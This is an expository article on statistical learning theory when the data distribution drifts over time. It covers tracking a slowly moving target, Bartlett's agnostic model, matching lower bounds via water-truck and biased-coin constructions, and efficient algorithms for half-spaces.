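# Learning from Drifting Distributions: Bounded L1 Drift, a Fixed Number of Distributions, and Rare Changes

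## The learning problem when the data source changes

Learning from drifting distributions is a branch of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a learner can predict after seeing examples. Standard theory assumes that all examples, past and future, come from one fixed source, but many real sources change. Spammers adopt new tricks, market conditions shift, and news about a country moves from sport to trade. Since the early 1990s, theorists have tried to work out how much change a learner can tolerate while it is still learning, which depends a good deal on the kind of change.

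### One fixed distribution

In the standard setting, an example is an input paired with its correct label. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with medical images, labeled 1 if they show a certain abnormality and 0 if they do not. The learner receives m examples drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution and must produce a function from inputs to labels. The function's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. Theorists call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct", because the guarantee is that the error is probably small.

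No guarantee is possible without restricting the functions considered, so the theory fixes a hypothesis class in advance, for instance all neural networks of one architecture. In the realizable case, some function in the class labels every example correctly. The agnostic case doesn't assume that such a function exists, and the learner's error has to be close to that of the best function in the class, even if that error is high. The difference between these two errors is the excess error.

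A class's flexibility matters more than the number of functions in it. The VC dimension d (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, d is 1 for the functions on a line that give 1 to every point right of some threshold and 0 to the rest. These functions can give a single point either label, but they can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. For half-spaces in n dimensions, d is n + 1, and for boxes with sides parallel to the axes, it is 2n.

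The most natural learner, empirical risk minimization, picks the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. Its error shrinks much faster in the realizable case than in the agnostic case. In the realizable case, a function with error ε makes no mistakes on m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which for ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000 is less than one in 20,000. Bad functions are therefore ruled out quickly, and the error falls roughly as d/m. In the agnostic case, every function makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. With 1,000 examples, the observed error rate of a function whose true error is 30% typically differs from 30% by about 1.5 percentage points, and this noise shrinks only as 1/√m. The excess error therefore falls as √(d/m). For d = 10 and m = 1,000, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

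These rates are essentially the best possible. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) closed the last gap with a learner whose excess error is at most a constant times √(L\*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m, where L\* is the error of the best function in the class and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Setting L\* to zero gives the d/m rate, and a constant L\* gives the square-root rate. The constant in the theorem is in the hundreds of millions, so the result is about rates, not practice. Empirical risk minimization is worse than this bound by at most logarithmic factors.

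### Why something must limit the change

All of this relies on old examples being informative about new ones. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, give an example where they are not. The target is the function that gives the correct labels at a given time. Before each example, an adversary picks the target at random from two functions, "always 1" and "always 0". The next label is then a coin flip, independent of everything the learner has seen, so no learner can expect to be right more than half the time.

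The class in this example has only two functions and VC dimension 1. There is no noise, since one of the two functions is exactly right at every step. If the target were fixed, a single example would identify it. The adversary does not need to react to the learner, as it can flip all its coins before the first example arrives.

Requiring the target to move only slightly at each step may not be enough to keep the loss low, depending on how the movement is measured. In *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift*, Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues consider a plane that separates positive inputs from negative ones and shifts by a tiny amount per step. If the adversary also chooses the inputs, it can place each one so close to the plane that its label depends on the direction of the shift, then choose that direction at random. This again forces an average loss of 1/2, even though the plane barely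 moves. A useful limit has to account for how much probability the change affects, or else restrict the number of changes.

Theorists have mainly used three limits on how the source changes. Under bounded drift, the source may change at every step, but consecutive distributions may differ by at most a small amount Δ, the drift rate. Under a fixed number of changes, each change may be of any size, but there is a cap on the number of changes or distinct distributions over the whole run. Under rare changes, each change may also be of any size and there is no cap on the total number, but the frequency of changes is limited.

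These limits permit different histories. A source with bounded drift can eventually reach any distribution. If up to 0.001 of the probability can move per step, then after 1,000 steps the source may have nothing in common with its starting distribution. A source limited to a few distributions can still switch often, where a switch is a step at which the source differs from the step before. In *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski allow at most K different conditional distributions (given the past) over T rounds. A source that alternates between two distributions has K = 2 but switches at every step.

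Most work on bounded drift also restricts the adversary to independent examples, though they need not be identically distributed. Helmbold and Long further require the adversary to fix the entire sequence of targets before it knows any of the random inputs, whereas Crammer and colleagues let it respond to the inputs so far.

### Measuring a change, and saying what changed

Suppose half of all incoming email is spam this week and 60% is spam next week. The probabilities of the two labels, "spam" and "not spam", change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). The total-variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Here it is 0.1, since "spam" gains 0.1 and "not spam" loses 0.1. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, which here is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. It is always twice the total-variation distance, because the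 total probability that some outcomes gain equals the total that others lose.

Papers differ in whether Δ denotes total variation or L1 distance, sometimes even when they report the same theorem. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) measures drift by the largest change in the probability of any subset, which is total variation. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) states Long's classical 1998 result in total variation, while *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) states it in L1 distance. The difference doesn't matter when a result hides its constants, but anyone putting numbers into an explicit bound should check the definition first.

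A data source can change in its inputs or in its labelling rule. If a hospital starts to examine older patients, the inputs change because the images are different, but what counts as an abnormality stays the same. If doctors revise the definition of the abnormality, the labelling rule changes, and the same images get different labels. Total variation is the usual measure of change in the inputs. For the labelling rule, Helmbold and Long use the probability that the old and new rules disagree on a random input.

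When only the inputs drift, old examples are still correctly labelled. They may come from a region where inputs now rarely fall, but some function in the class can still fit all of them. Barve and Long, in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996), prove that if the drift is slow enough and the examples are noise-free, any learner that fits all its examples is good enough. When the target moves, some old labels become wrong. Helmbold and Long point out that there may then be no function in the class that fits more than a few of the most recent examples.

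Letting the joint distribution of inputs and labels drift, as Bartlett did for the agnostic case, covers changes in both the input distribution and the target. Suppose the input distribution stays fixed and the new target disagrees with the old one on inputs of total probability Δ. The joint distribution has then moved by exactly Δ in total variation, because those inputs paired with their old labels had probability Δ and now have probability zero. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) instead lets the input distribution and the target each move under its own limit.

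### Four yardsticks

"Learning well" can mean several things, even when the source and its limit are fixed. Suppose the learner receives T examples, one from each of T successive distributions.

The drifting PAC criterion, as Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012) describe it in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, considers only the error under the next distribution of the function the learner chooses after the T examples. As in ordinary PAC learning, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the examples.

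Tracking error is the probability of a mistake on the next example, taken over the random draw of both the past examples and the next one. In Helmbold and Long's definition, a learner tracks a class to accuracy ε if, after some start-up period, this probability is at most ε at every step, for every input distribution and every permitted sequence of targets. If the error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ, then the tracking error is at most ε + δ. In the agnostic case, both criteria usually apply to excess error, which is the learner's error minus that of the best function in the class at that moment.

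A learner can also estimate the past sequence, receiving the whole record first and then estimating the target at each step. Its score is the average error of those estimates. This is often easier than prediction, because examples from step 510 can help reconstruct the target at step 500.

Regret is a measure from online learning, where the learner repeatedly predicts a label and then sees the true one, often without any assumption about the data's distribution. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator. The comparator is the best single function in hindsight for static regret, and a changing sequence of functions for dynamic or shifting regret. Crammer and colleagues use the best sequence in which each function is close to the one before it, except for at most K large shifts.

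Helmbold and Long's coin-flipping adversary shows that a learner can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose the learner guesses at random for 10,000 steps. Its tracking error and drifting PAC error are both 1/2. Its estimates of past targets can still be perfect, because each label reveals which of the two constant functions was the target at that step. Its static regret is also small. The better constant function gets about 4,960 labels wrong on average and the learner about 5,000, so the regret is around 40, and the regret per step tends to zero as the run gets longer. Measured against the true sequence of targets, which makes no mistakes, the regret is about 5,000. A guarantee of vanishing static regret per step is therefore consistent with a learner that predicts the next label no better than chance.

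Comparing a bound on average error with a guarantee for every step is also little help in judging which source is harder to learn. If the target may jump anywhere, even just once in a thousand steps, then at the step of the jump the learner can be wrong with probability 1/2 or more, whatever algorithm it uses. Its average error over the thousand steps may still be very low. So with arbitrary jumps one has to bound an average or exempt the steps just after a jump, whereas with bounded drift it is reasonable to ask for a guarantee at each step.

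The papers also differ, more superficially, in how they state their results. Some fix the drift rate and bound the error, while others, including Helmbold and Long's, fix the error ε and bound the drift a learner can tolerate. The two forms are equivalent, so if the tolerable drift shrinks as ε², the error grows as the square root of the drift.

### Why the error does not go to zero

More data drives the excess error to zero when the distribution is fixed, but not when it keeps drifting. Crammer and colleagues explain that even a learner that knew the target perfectly at one step could be wrong at the next, because the target can move in between. If a fair coin decides whether the target flips its labels on a set of inputs that has probability Δ, any prediction on that set is wrong half the time, so the learner's expected error is at least Δ/2.

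That is the lower limit for a learner that knows the recent past perfectly. Real learners do worse, since they may get only one example before the target moves again. Bartlett's upper bound for a source whose distribution drifts has the typical shape. It first falls as d/t, where t is the number of examples so far, and then levels off at order d^(2/3)Δ^(1/2). With d = 10 and a drift Δ of one in a million per step, and ignoring constants, the bound levels off near 0.005 after about two thousand examples.

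The average error can still go to zero when the drift is not persistent. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) allows the drift rate to vary over time and gives conditions under which the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of examples. The average error can also go to zero if the number of jumps stays fixed as the run gets longer, because the mistakes made while recovering from them are averaged over more steps.

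The level at which the error settles depends on a trade-off between statistical error and drift error. A learner that knows the source is changing will often train only on a window of the m most recent examples. If the window is short, the learner has too little data and fits chance patterns, which causes statistical error. Drift error arises when the window is long, because many of its examples come from the source as it was before it changed. Lengthening the window reduces the statistical error but can increase the drift error, so the best length lies in between and depends on the speed of the drift. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) still uses this split, dividing excess error into an estimation part, a drift part, and an approximation part for what the model class cannot express.

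The drift error is harder to determine than the statistical error. The learner can bound the statistical error before any data arrive, using only the flexibility of the class and the length of the window. The drift error depends on how far the source has moved, and Mazzetto and Upfal stress that the learner may have only one example from each distribution to judge that by.

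## A target that moves slowly while the inputs stay the same

The mildest form of drift changes only the labelling rule, and only a little at a time. Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, introduced the model that most later work builds on, and their 1994 journal paper improved the results. They motivate the model with Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years and woke to a world he no longer understood. In their version, he wakes at regular intervals, judges whether an action is appropriate, and hears the right answer just before he sleeps again. They ask how long he can nap before his judgments become unreliable.

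### The model

Every input comes independently from a fixed distribution D, which the learner does not know. The learner knows a class H of yes/no functions with VC dimension d. Before the first input, an adversary chooses D and an endless sequence of targets f₁, f₂, … from H. Consecutive targets disagree on a random input from D with probability at most Δ. At step t, the learner sees an input x_t, predicts its label, and then sees the true label f_t(x_t).

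Drift in this sense depends on how often inputs fall where the target changes. The target may change over a large region at once if inputs almost never fall there, but a change on a single common input may exceed the limit.

A learner tracks H to accuracy ε if its tracking error stays at or below ε after some start-up period, which must be the same for every D and every permitted sequence of targets.

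The problem is realizable at every step, but the correct function may differ from step to step, and the learner may see only one label from each function.

### Old labels as a little noise

Helmbold and Long's algorithm keeps the last m examples, where m is about (d/ε) log(1/ε). It finds the function in H that disagrees with the fewest of them and uses that function to predict the next label.

This works because the window is like a sample labeled by a fixed target, with a few wrong labels mixed in. If that fixed target is the next step's target, a stored label is wrong when the next step's target would label the same input differently. The target moves by at most Δ per step, so a label from i steps earlier is wrong with probability at most iΔ. The expected number of wrong labels in a window of m labels is therefore at most m(m + 1)Δ/2. If Δ is one in a million and m is 1,000, this bound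 is about half a label.

The proof then goes as follows, for a learner that minimizes disagreements exactly.

1. Suppose the drift is slow enough that the expected number of out-of-date labels is at most εm/24. By a standard tail bound, the actual number exceeds twice that, εm/12, with probability at most ε/6.
2. The next target therefore disagrees with at most εm/12 of the stored labels. The function that the learner picks has the fewest disagreements in H, so it also disagrees with at most εm/12.
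3. Where the chosen function and the next target differ on a stored input, one of them must disagree with the stored label. So they differ on at most εm/6 of the stored inputs.
4. With a window of this length, the probability is at most ε/3 that H contains any function that differs from the next target on more than ε/3 of all inputs, but on so few of the stored ones.
5. Outside these unlucky cases the chosen function has error at most ε/3, and the total probability of a mistake is below ε.

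Step 4 determines the window's length. A function with error ε/3 should differ from the target on about εm/3 stored inputs, and the chance that it differs on only half as many shrinks exponentially in εm. The chance that any such function in H does this must also be small. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (em/d)^d different labellings of m inputs, so εm has to be somewhat larger than d log(m/d). This gives m of order (d/ε) log(1/ε).

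The tolerable drift follows from step 1. The expected number of out-of-date labels is about m²Δ/2 and has to stay below εm/24, so Δ can be at most about ε/(12m). Substituting the window length for m makes this bound a constant times ε²/(d log(1/ε)).

The drift rate depends on step 4 ruling out only bad functions that look good. A more obvious proof would use the window to estimate the error of every function in H accurately. That takes about d/ε² examples, as in the agnostic case, and the target can move further during such a long window, so the tolerable drift would be only of order ε³/d. Helmbold and Long get a rate of this kind, ε³/(d log(1/ε)), when the targets may lie outside H and the learner competes with the best function in H.

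Step 1 also depends on the adversary fixing the targets in advance. The inputs are then independent of the targets, so each old label is wrong only with the probability that the drift allows. An adversary that could see the inputs first might change the target on exactly the examples that the learner had stored.

### Drift rate and error

Solving the tolerable drift for ε gives an error of about √(dΔ log(1/Δ)), which is how Hanneke and colleagues restate the result. Apart from the logarithm, the same error follows from balancing statistical error against drift error. A window of m examples has a statistical error of about d/m, as for a fixed target, and a drift error of about mΔ. The two are equal at m = √(d/Δ), where each is √(dΔ). For d = 10 and a drift of one in a million per step, the best window is about 3,200 examples and the error is about 0.003, ignoring constants and logarithms.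 On average, at most about d/2 = 5 of those 3,200 labels are out of date.

Because of the square root, the target has to move a quarter as fast to halve the error. In some applications the learner can arrange this by sampling more often. Helmbold and Long give the example of an assembly line whose machines slowly drift out of alignment. Inspecting an item may be expensive or destroy it, so the factory wants to inspect as few as possible. If the machines drift at a steady rate per hour, inspecting four times as many items per hour cuts the drift between inspections to a quarter, which halves the error.

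The proof uses only the total number of out-of-date labels in the window, not the limit on each step. So the target may stand still for a long time and then move quickly, provided that the targets in the window are on average within ε/24 of the next target. Hanneke and colleagues use this to bound the error for drift rates that vary over time, at first for a learner that knows the rates.

### The water trucks

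On some common classes, no learner can do much better than this, even with unlimited computing power. Helmbold and Long explain why with a water truck that drives slowly down a dusty road. The truck is either spraying or empty, with equal probability. Every minute, someone picks a random point on the road and asks the learner whether it is wet. Points ahead of the truck are always dry. The learner can only guess about the first point behind the truck, but once it is told the answer, it knows whether the truck is spraying and makes no more mistakes.

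The learner makes half a mistake per truck on average. With one truck on each of n roads, each independently spraying or empty, the learner has to find out about every truck separately. The class BASIC_n formalizes this. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces, which represent the roads, and each function in the class labels an initial stretch of each piece 1. Its VC dimension is n, because one point on each piece can be labeled in every combination.

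The adversary picks a step late in the run, after the learner's start-up period, and leaves the trucks parked until t = √(n/Δ) steps before it. Then each truck advances by a stretch of probability Δ/n per step, so the target as a whole moves by at most Δ. For the learner to be reduced to guessing at the chosen step, two things have to happen:

- The new point lies behind a truck. The trucks have passed a total probability of tΔ = √(nΔ), so this is its chance.
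- No earlier point on the same road was behind the truck when it came up. About t²Δ/(2n) = 1/2 such points are expected, so the chance of none is about e^(−1/2), or 0.6.

The learner then guesses wrong half the time, so its error is at least about 0.3√(nΔ). The rigorous calculation gives a smaller bound, √(nΔ)/e². So for ε up to 1/e², no algorithm can track BASIC_n to accuracy ε if Δ is at least e⁴ε²/n.

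If the adversary starts moving the target earlier, the target moves farther, but the learner is more likely to have detected the movement. The best lead time t is √(n/Δ), which is also the best length for the learner's window.

The bound carries over to half-spaces and boxes, because both contain a copy of BASIC_n. For half-spaces, each road can lie along its own axis of n-dimensional space. A single plane can cut each axis at a different point, separating wet from dry on all the roads at once. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction of this kind for its own lower bound. An n-dimensional box can separate wet from dry on 2n roads, so the limit for boxes is e⁴ε²/(2n).

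Some classes are easier. The class that contains only "always 0" and "always 1" also has VC dimension 1, but its two functions disagree on every input. Under any drift limit below 1, the target can't move at all, so one example is enough to learn it permanently. The rate √(dΔ) is an upper bound for every class of VC dimension d, but only some classes, including half-spaces and boxes, are that hard, though Ma and colleagues describe the rate as optimal for any class of VC dimension d.

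The upper and lower bounds also match only in rate. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, Helmbold and Long's constants require a window of about 145,000 examples and guarantee success for drift up to about 6 in 100 million per step. Their lower bound for BASIC_10 rules out success only from a drift of about 0.05. These two drift rates differ by a factor of nearly a million, mostly because the constants are loose, and Helmbold and Long list "optimizing the constants" as an open problem.

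### Removing the logarithm

*The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1998; journal version 1999) removed the remaining factor of log(1/ε), another problem on that list. According to Hanneke and colleagues, Long showed that a learner can track any class of VC dimension d to accuracy ε, after a start-up period of order d/ε, as long as the drift is at most a constant times ε²/d. This matches the water-truck bound up to constants. The gain is modest, since √(log(1/Δ)) is only about 3.7 at a drift of one in a million. Long also let the input distribution change gradually.

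His method modifies the one-inclusion graph, a strategy that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth devised for fixed targets. The learner predicts the new input's label directly, without first choosing a function from H. It lists every way that functions in H can label the m labelled inputs and the new one. Each labelling is a node of the graph, and an edge joins two labellings that differ on exactly one input. The learner gives every edge a direction in advance. When the m known labels leave the new one undecided, exactly two labellings are still possible, and an edge joins them. The learner predicts the label that the new input has in the labelling this edge points to.

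For a class of VC dimension d, one can choose the directions so that at most d edges leave any node. The learner is wrong only when the edge points away from the true labelling, which can happen for at most d of the m + 1 inputs. The new input is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so the probability of a mistake is at most d/(m + 1), with no logarithmic factor. When the target moves, the labels in the window may fit no function in H, and then the true record isn't a node of the graph. Long therefore had to modify the strategy, and Hanneke and colleagues call the modification beautiful but "somewhat involved".

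Helmbold and Long had also wondered whether a learner might do significantly better by gradually reducing the weight of older examples instead of dropping them all at once. The lower bound for half-spaces and boxes applies to every algorithm, so for these classes weighting can at most improve the constants and remove the logarithm in the worst case.

When the target stays fixed and the inputs drift instead, the tolerable drift rate is of the same order. *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* gives a rate of ε²/(d log(1/ε)) for any learner that fits all its examples.

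### Learners that run in reasonable time

None of these guarantees covers running time. Finding the function with the fewest disagreements can take exponential time, even when only a few labels are wrong. Finding a function that fits every example, if one exists, is called the consistency problem, and it is often much easier. For half-spaces it is a linear program, and for boxes one can take the smallest box around the positive examples.

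Helmbold and Long show how to use a fast solver for the consistency problem to minimize disagreements approximately. Suppose the best function in H disagrees with only a few examples in the window. The learner draws a random subsample of the window and runs the solver on it. If the subsample misses all of those examples, the best function fits it perfectly, and the function the solver returns will probably fit most of the window. The number of such examples is unknown, so the learner tries different guesses, draws many subsamples for each, and keeps the function with the fewest disagreements on the whole window.

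The subsample has to be large enough to rule out bad functions but small enough to have a fair chance of missing the bad examples. With d = 10 and a window of 10,000 examples, ten of them bad, the analysis requires about 4,900 draws to find a function with at most 7d + 1 = 71 times the minimum number of disagreements. Roughly one subsample in 130 of that size misses all ten bad examples. Lowering the factor to eight requires about 71,500 draws, and only about one subsample in 10^31 then misses them all. The reduction therefore uses a factor of 7d + 1.

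This looser fit reduces the tolerable drift by another factor of d, to a constant times ε²/(d² log(1/ε)). The error rises from about √(dΔ) to about d√Δ, or from 0.003 to 0.01 in the running example. Ma and colleagues describe a simpler way to get the same rate. If the learner shortens the window to about 1/√Δ examples, or 1,000 here, there is a constant probability that no label in it is out of date. The learner can then run the solver on the whole window, with a statistical error of about d/m = d√Δ.

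The reduction shows that if a learner can efficiently learn a class from a fixed target, and outputs a function from that class, then the class can also be tracked efficiently. The drift the tracker can tolerate shrinks only polynomially as the problem gets harder, and its memory doesn't grow with the length of the run. Improving the approximation looks hard, because Kearns and Li had shown that removing the dependence on d for boxes would also yield a better approximation algorithm for set cover, a well-studied problem on which there had been no significant progress since the 1970s. Helmbold and Long noted that other methods might still get around this obstacle.

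Hanneke and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, when the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere. Its error is of order √(dΔ), up to logarithmic factors. The Perceptron variant that Crammer and colleagues had analysed earlier has an error of about (dΔ)^(1/4) in this setting, or 0.06 in the running example.

The algorithm works in batches of about √(d/Δ) examples and uses the plane it learned in one batch for all its predictions in the next. It starts each batch with the Perceptron rule, which tilts the plane after every mistake, until the plane is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs. It then refines the plane in rounds, each time looking only at examples in a thin band around the current plane and searching for a nearby plane that does better on them. The search minimizes a convex penalty instead of the number of mistakes,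 which makes it computationally easy. Each round halves both the error and the width of the band.

The uniform distribution makes this possible, because the probability that two planes disagree is then proportional to the angle between them. A small drift is therefore a small rotation, and almost all the inputs on which the old and new planes disagree lie close to the boundary. The learner also needs few labels outside the band. A version that requests only the labels it uses needs them for a fraction of about √(dΔ) of the inputs, again up to logarithms. This would suit a factory where inspecting an item destroys it.

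For other input distributions, two planes can be far apart and still disagree on very few inputs. Ma and colleagues handle this under a weaker assumption, that no input (scaled to length 1) lies within a distance γ, the margin, of the target's plane. They use a window of about 1/√(γΔ), which is longer than the consistency method can use, and there may be no half-space that fits all of it. Their learner takes a small gradient step after each mistake instead of solving for such a half-space. The proof bounds the prediction error directly, so successive planes need not be close. The error is about √Δ/γ^(3/2), compared with √Δ/γ² for the consistency method. With γ = 0.1 and a drift of one in a million, that is 0.03 instead of 0.1. A learner with unlimited time can reach √Δ/γ, or 0.01.

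| Learner | Inputs | Polynomial time? | Error, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest disagreements (Helmbold and Long) | any | not in general | √(dΔ) |
| Modified one-inclusion graph (Long) | any | not in general | √(dΔ), with no logarithm |
| Consistency reduction for half-spaces (Helmbold and Long) | any | yes | d√Δ |
| Perceptron variant (Crammer and colleagues) | uniform on a sphere | yes | (dΔ)^(1/4) |
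| Batches with a shrinking band (Hanneke and colleagues) | uniform on a sphere | yes | √(dΔ) |
| Gradient steps (Ma and colleagues) | margin γ | yes | √Δ/γ^(3/2) |

In June 2026, Ma and colleagues still listed d√Δ as the best error of any efficient learner for half-spaces with no assumption on the inputs. That is √d times the error possible without a time limit.

### When the labels are also noisy

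The gap between what is possible and what can be computed efficiently seems to widen when labels are noisy as well as out of date. Ma and colleagues study Massart noise, where each label is flipped independently with a probability that may depend on the input but never exceeds some η below 1/2. They let the joint distribution of inputs and labels drift by at most Δ in total variation. With unlimited computing time, the noise only multiplies the excess error of about √(dΔ) by 1/√(1 − 2η).

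Their efficient learner for half-spaces with a margin has error at most about η + Δ^(1/3)/γ. When the drift Δ is one in a million, Δ^(1/3) is 0.01 and Δ^(1/2) is 0.001, so the second term is ten times what a √Δ rate would give. They also present evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on the exponent 1/3, even if every label has the same chance of being flipped.

The evidence comes from an example similar to the water trucks. The correct label is 1 everywhere until shortly before the end, when a region of 0s starts to grow slowly from one side. There are exponentially many possible sides, and the learner doesn't know which one it is. A third of the labels are flipped at random, which hides the growing region. Ma and colleagues prove that no low-degree polynomial of the data can reliably detect the region. Many known efficient algorithms amount to computing such polynomials, and a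 standard conjecture extends the result to all polynomial-time algorithms for problems of this kind.

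## A whole distribution that moves slowly in L1 distance

In most applications, the inputs drift as well as the labelling rule. A spam filter receives new kinds of both legitimate email and spam, and some messages are ambiguous enough that two readers would label them differently. Bartlett's 1992 model allows for both drift and ambiguous labels by limiting only how fast the joint distribution of inputs and labels can change.

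### Bartlett's model

At each step t, the learner sees a single example (x_t, y_t) drawn from a joint distribution P_t. The examples are independent, and the total-variation distance between P_t and P_{t+1} is at most Δ. The learner knows the class H and its VC dimension d, and in the classical results it also knows Δ, but it does not know any of the distributions.

The limit applies to the total movement, whether it comes from shifting inputs, a changing target, or noisier labels. Helmbold and Long's moving target, with the same drift rate Δ, is the special case with fixed inputs and no noise.

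Total variation also measures how stale an old example is. If two distributions are at distance Δ, one can draw an example from each so that the two differ with probability Δ. An example from i steps ago can therefore be paired with a current one so that they differ with probability at most iΔ. For a drift Δ of 0.00001, a window of 1,000 examples contains on average at most about five that differ from their current counterparts.

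Mistaking an L1 limit for a total-variation limit changes the cube-root rate derived below by a factor of about 1.26.

H need not contain a function that fits the data perfectly, so the measure of performance is excess error. The best function can change abruptly even when the distribution moves slowly. If two very different functions have errors of 20.000% and 20.001%, a single small step in the distribution can reverse their order. A learner that keeps using the previous best function would then have only slightly more error than the new best.

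### The best window

The learner picks the function in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the last m examples. The analysis compares each function's observed error rate on these examples with its true error under the current distribution.

1. The observed error rate of a function differs by chance from its average true error over the m distributions in the window. The examples are independent, so the largest such difference over all of H is about √(d/m), just as for a fixed source. This is the statistical error.
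2. "The function mislabels the example" is an event, so its probability changes by at most Δ per step. The average true error over the window therefore differs from the current error by at most about mΔ. This is the drift error.
3. For every function in H, the observed error rate is thus within √(d/m) + mΔ of the current error.
4. The chosen function made no more mistakes in the window than the function that is currently best. The window may flatter the chosen function by the amount in step 3 and put the best one at a disadvantage by the same amount. The excess error is therefore at most twice that amount.

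With constants set to one, √(d/m) + mΔ is smallest at m = (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3), where it equals about 1.9(dΔ)^(1/3). The excess error is therefore of order (dΔ)^(1/3). For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window is about 2,900 examples, which gives a statistical error of 0.058 and a drift error of 0.029, for a total of about 0.088.

The exact window length matters little, since halving the best window raises the total error by 11% and doubling it raises the error by 14%. The constants matter more. If the statistical error is c√(d/m), the best window and the total error both grow by a factor of c^(2/3), so c = 4 gives a window of about 7,400 and an error of 0.22. Mohri and Muñoz Medina derive the bound in this explicit form, using a finer measure of drift than total variation. Their guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, and a smaller δ means a larger c.

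The learner needs enough examples to fill the window before this guarantee applies. Until then, it should use everything it has.

Bartlett had shown that some positive drift rate permits learning in this setting. In *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, Barve and Long then nearly settled which rates do. They proved that a learner can reach excess error ε if Δ is at most about ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and that no learner can do so unless Δ is at most about ε³/d. Long removed the logarithm two years later, so the two conditions now match up to a constant. In the running example, ignoring constants, the logarithm had raised the error bound from 0.046 to about 0.065. The logarithm came from the bound on the statistical error, because older proofs treat all the labellings that H can produce as unrelated. A technique called chaining avoids it by using the fact that many of these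 labellings are nearly the same.

### Why one rate is a cube root and the other a square root

If, at every step, some function in H labels every example correctly, the same drift causes much less error. The drift error is still about mΔ, but the statistical error is only d/m, and balancing the two gives Helmbold and Long's √(dΔ). This holds even if the input distribution also changes, because the current target mislabels an example from i steps ago with probability at most iΔ. In the running example, the best window is 1,000 examples and the error is about 0.02.

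| Window m | Statistical + drift error, agnostic | Statistical + drift error, realizable |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.183 + 0.003 = 0.186 | 0.033 + 0.003 = 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 + 0.010 = 0.110 | 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 + 0.029 = 0.088 | 0.003 + 0.029 = 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 + 0.100 = 0.132 | 0.001 + 0.100 = 0.101 |

The exponents depend on how many examples the learner needs. In the realizable case, it needs about d/ε examples to reach error ε, and the distribution can move by up to dΔ/ε in that time. This movement must not exceed ε, so Δ can be at most about ε²/d, and the error grows as the square root of Δ. In the agnostic case, the learner has to compare error rates that may differ by only ε, which takes about d/ε² examples. The distribution can then move by up to dΔ/ε², so Δ can be at most about ε³/d, and the error grows as the cube root of Δ.

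Halving the excess error in the agnostic case requires the distribution to move an eighth as fast. The factory with the slowly drifting machines would therefore need eight times as many inspections per hour, not four.

### Coins that slowly become biased

The cube root is a limit for any method, not just the window method. Mazzetto and Upfal prove this using d inputs that H can label in every combination. Each input has probability 1/d, and its label is nearly a fair coin flip. They limit how far past distributions may lie from the present one, so part of the bias can appear in the labels in a single jump. Under a per-step limit, the bias has to grow from zero, and the argument runs as follows.

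Every coin is fair until r steps before the end. From then on, each coin's probability of showing 1 rises or falls by Δ per step, in a direction the adversary chose at random for that coin. The joint distribution moves by exactly Δ per step. At the end, each coin has a bias of rΔ, and the best function predicts the more likely side of every coin. If a learner predicts the less likely side of a coin, its probability of error on that input is 2rΔ higher.

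In the running example with r = 2,900, the learner sees each of the ten coins about 290 times during the drift. The final bias is 0.029, but the average bias over those flips is half that, and chance alone moves the observed frequency by about 0.029. Examples from before the drift are useless. Even with the best weighting of the flips, the learner picks the wrong side for about 28% of the coins, which gives an excess error of about 0.016, roughly a fifth of the 0.088 from the window calculation.

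The adversary faces a trade-off in choosing r. If the movement starts earlier, the coins end up more biased and each mistake adds more to the learner's error, but the learner has more evidence. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) describes this trade-off for a closely related construction. The adversary's best r is of order (d/Δ²)^(1/3), the same order as the learner's best window.

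This bound applies to every class of VC dimension d, whereas in the realizable case only some classes force an error of order √(dΔ). For example, the class that contains only "always 0" and "always 1" was trivial for a noise-free target, but it forces an error of order Δ^(1/3) when the labels are flips of a coin whose bias changes slowly.

Mazzetto and Upfal show in the density paper that a learner can't avoid the lower bound for a single moment by doing better most of the time. The task is to estimate a drifting distribution over k possible outcomes. They divide an endless run into blocks. Each block starts and ends with all outcomes equally likely, and the distribution moves away and back in between. Information from one block doesn't help the learner in the next. The resulting lower bound on the average error over the run, measured in total variation, is of order (kΔ)^(1/3) for any Δ below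 1/k. They note that the result carries over to agnostic classification.

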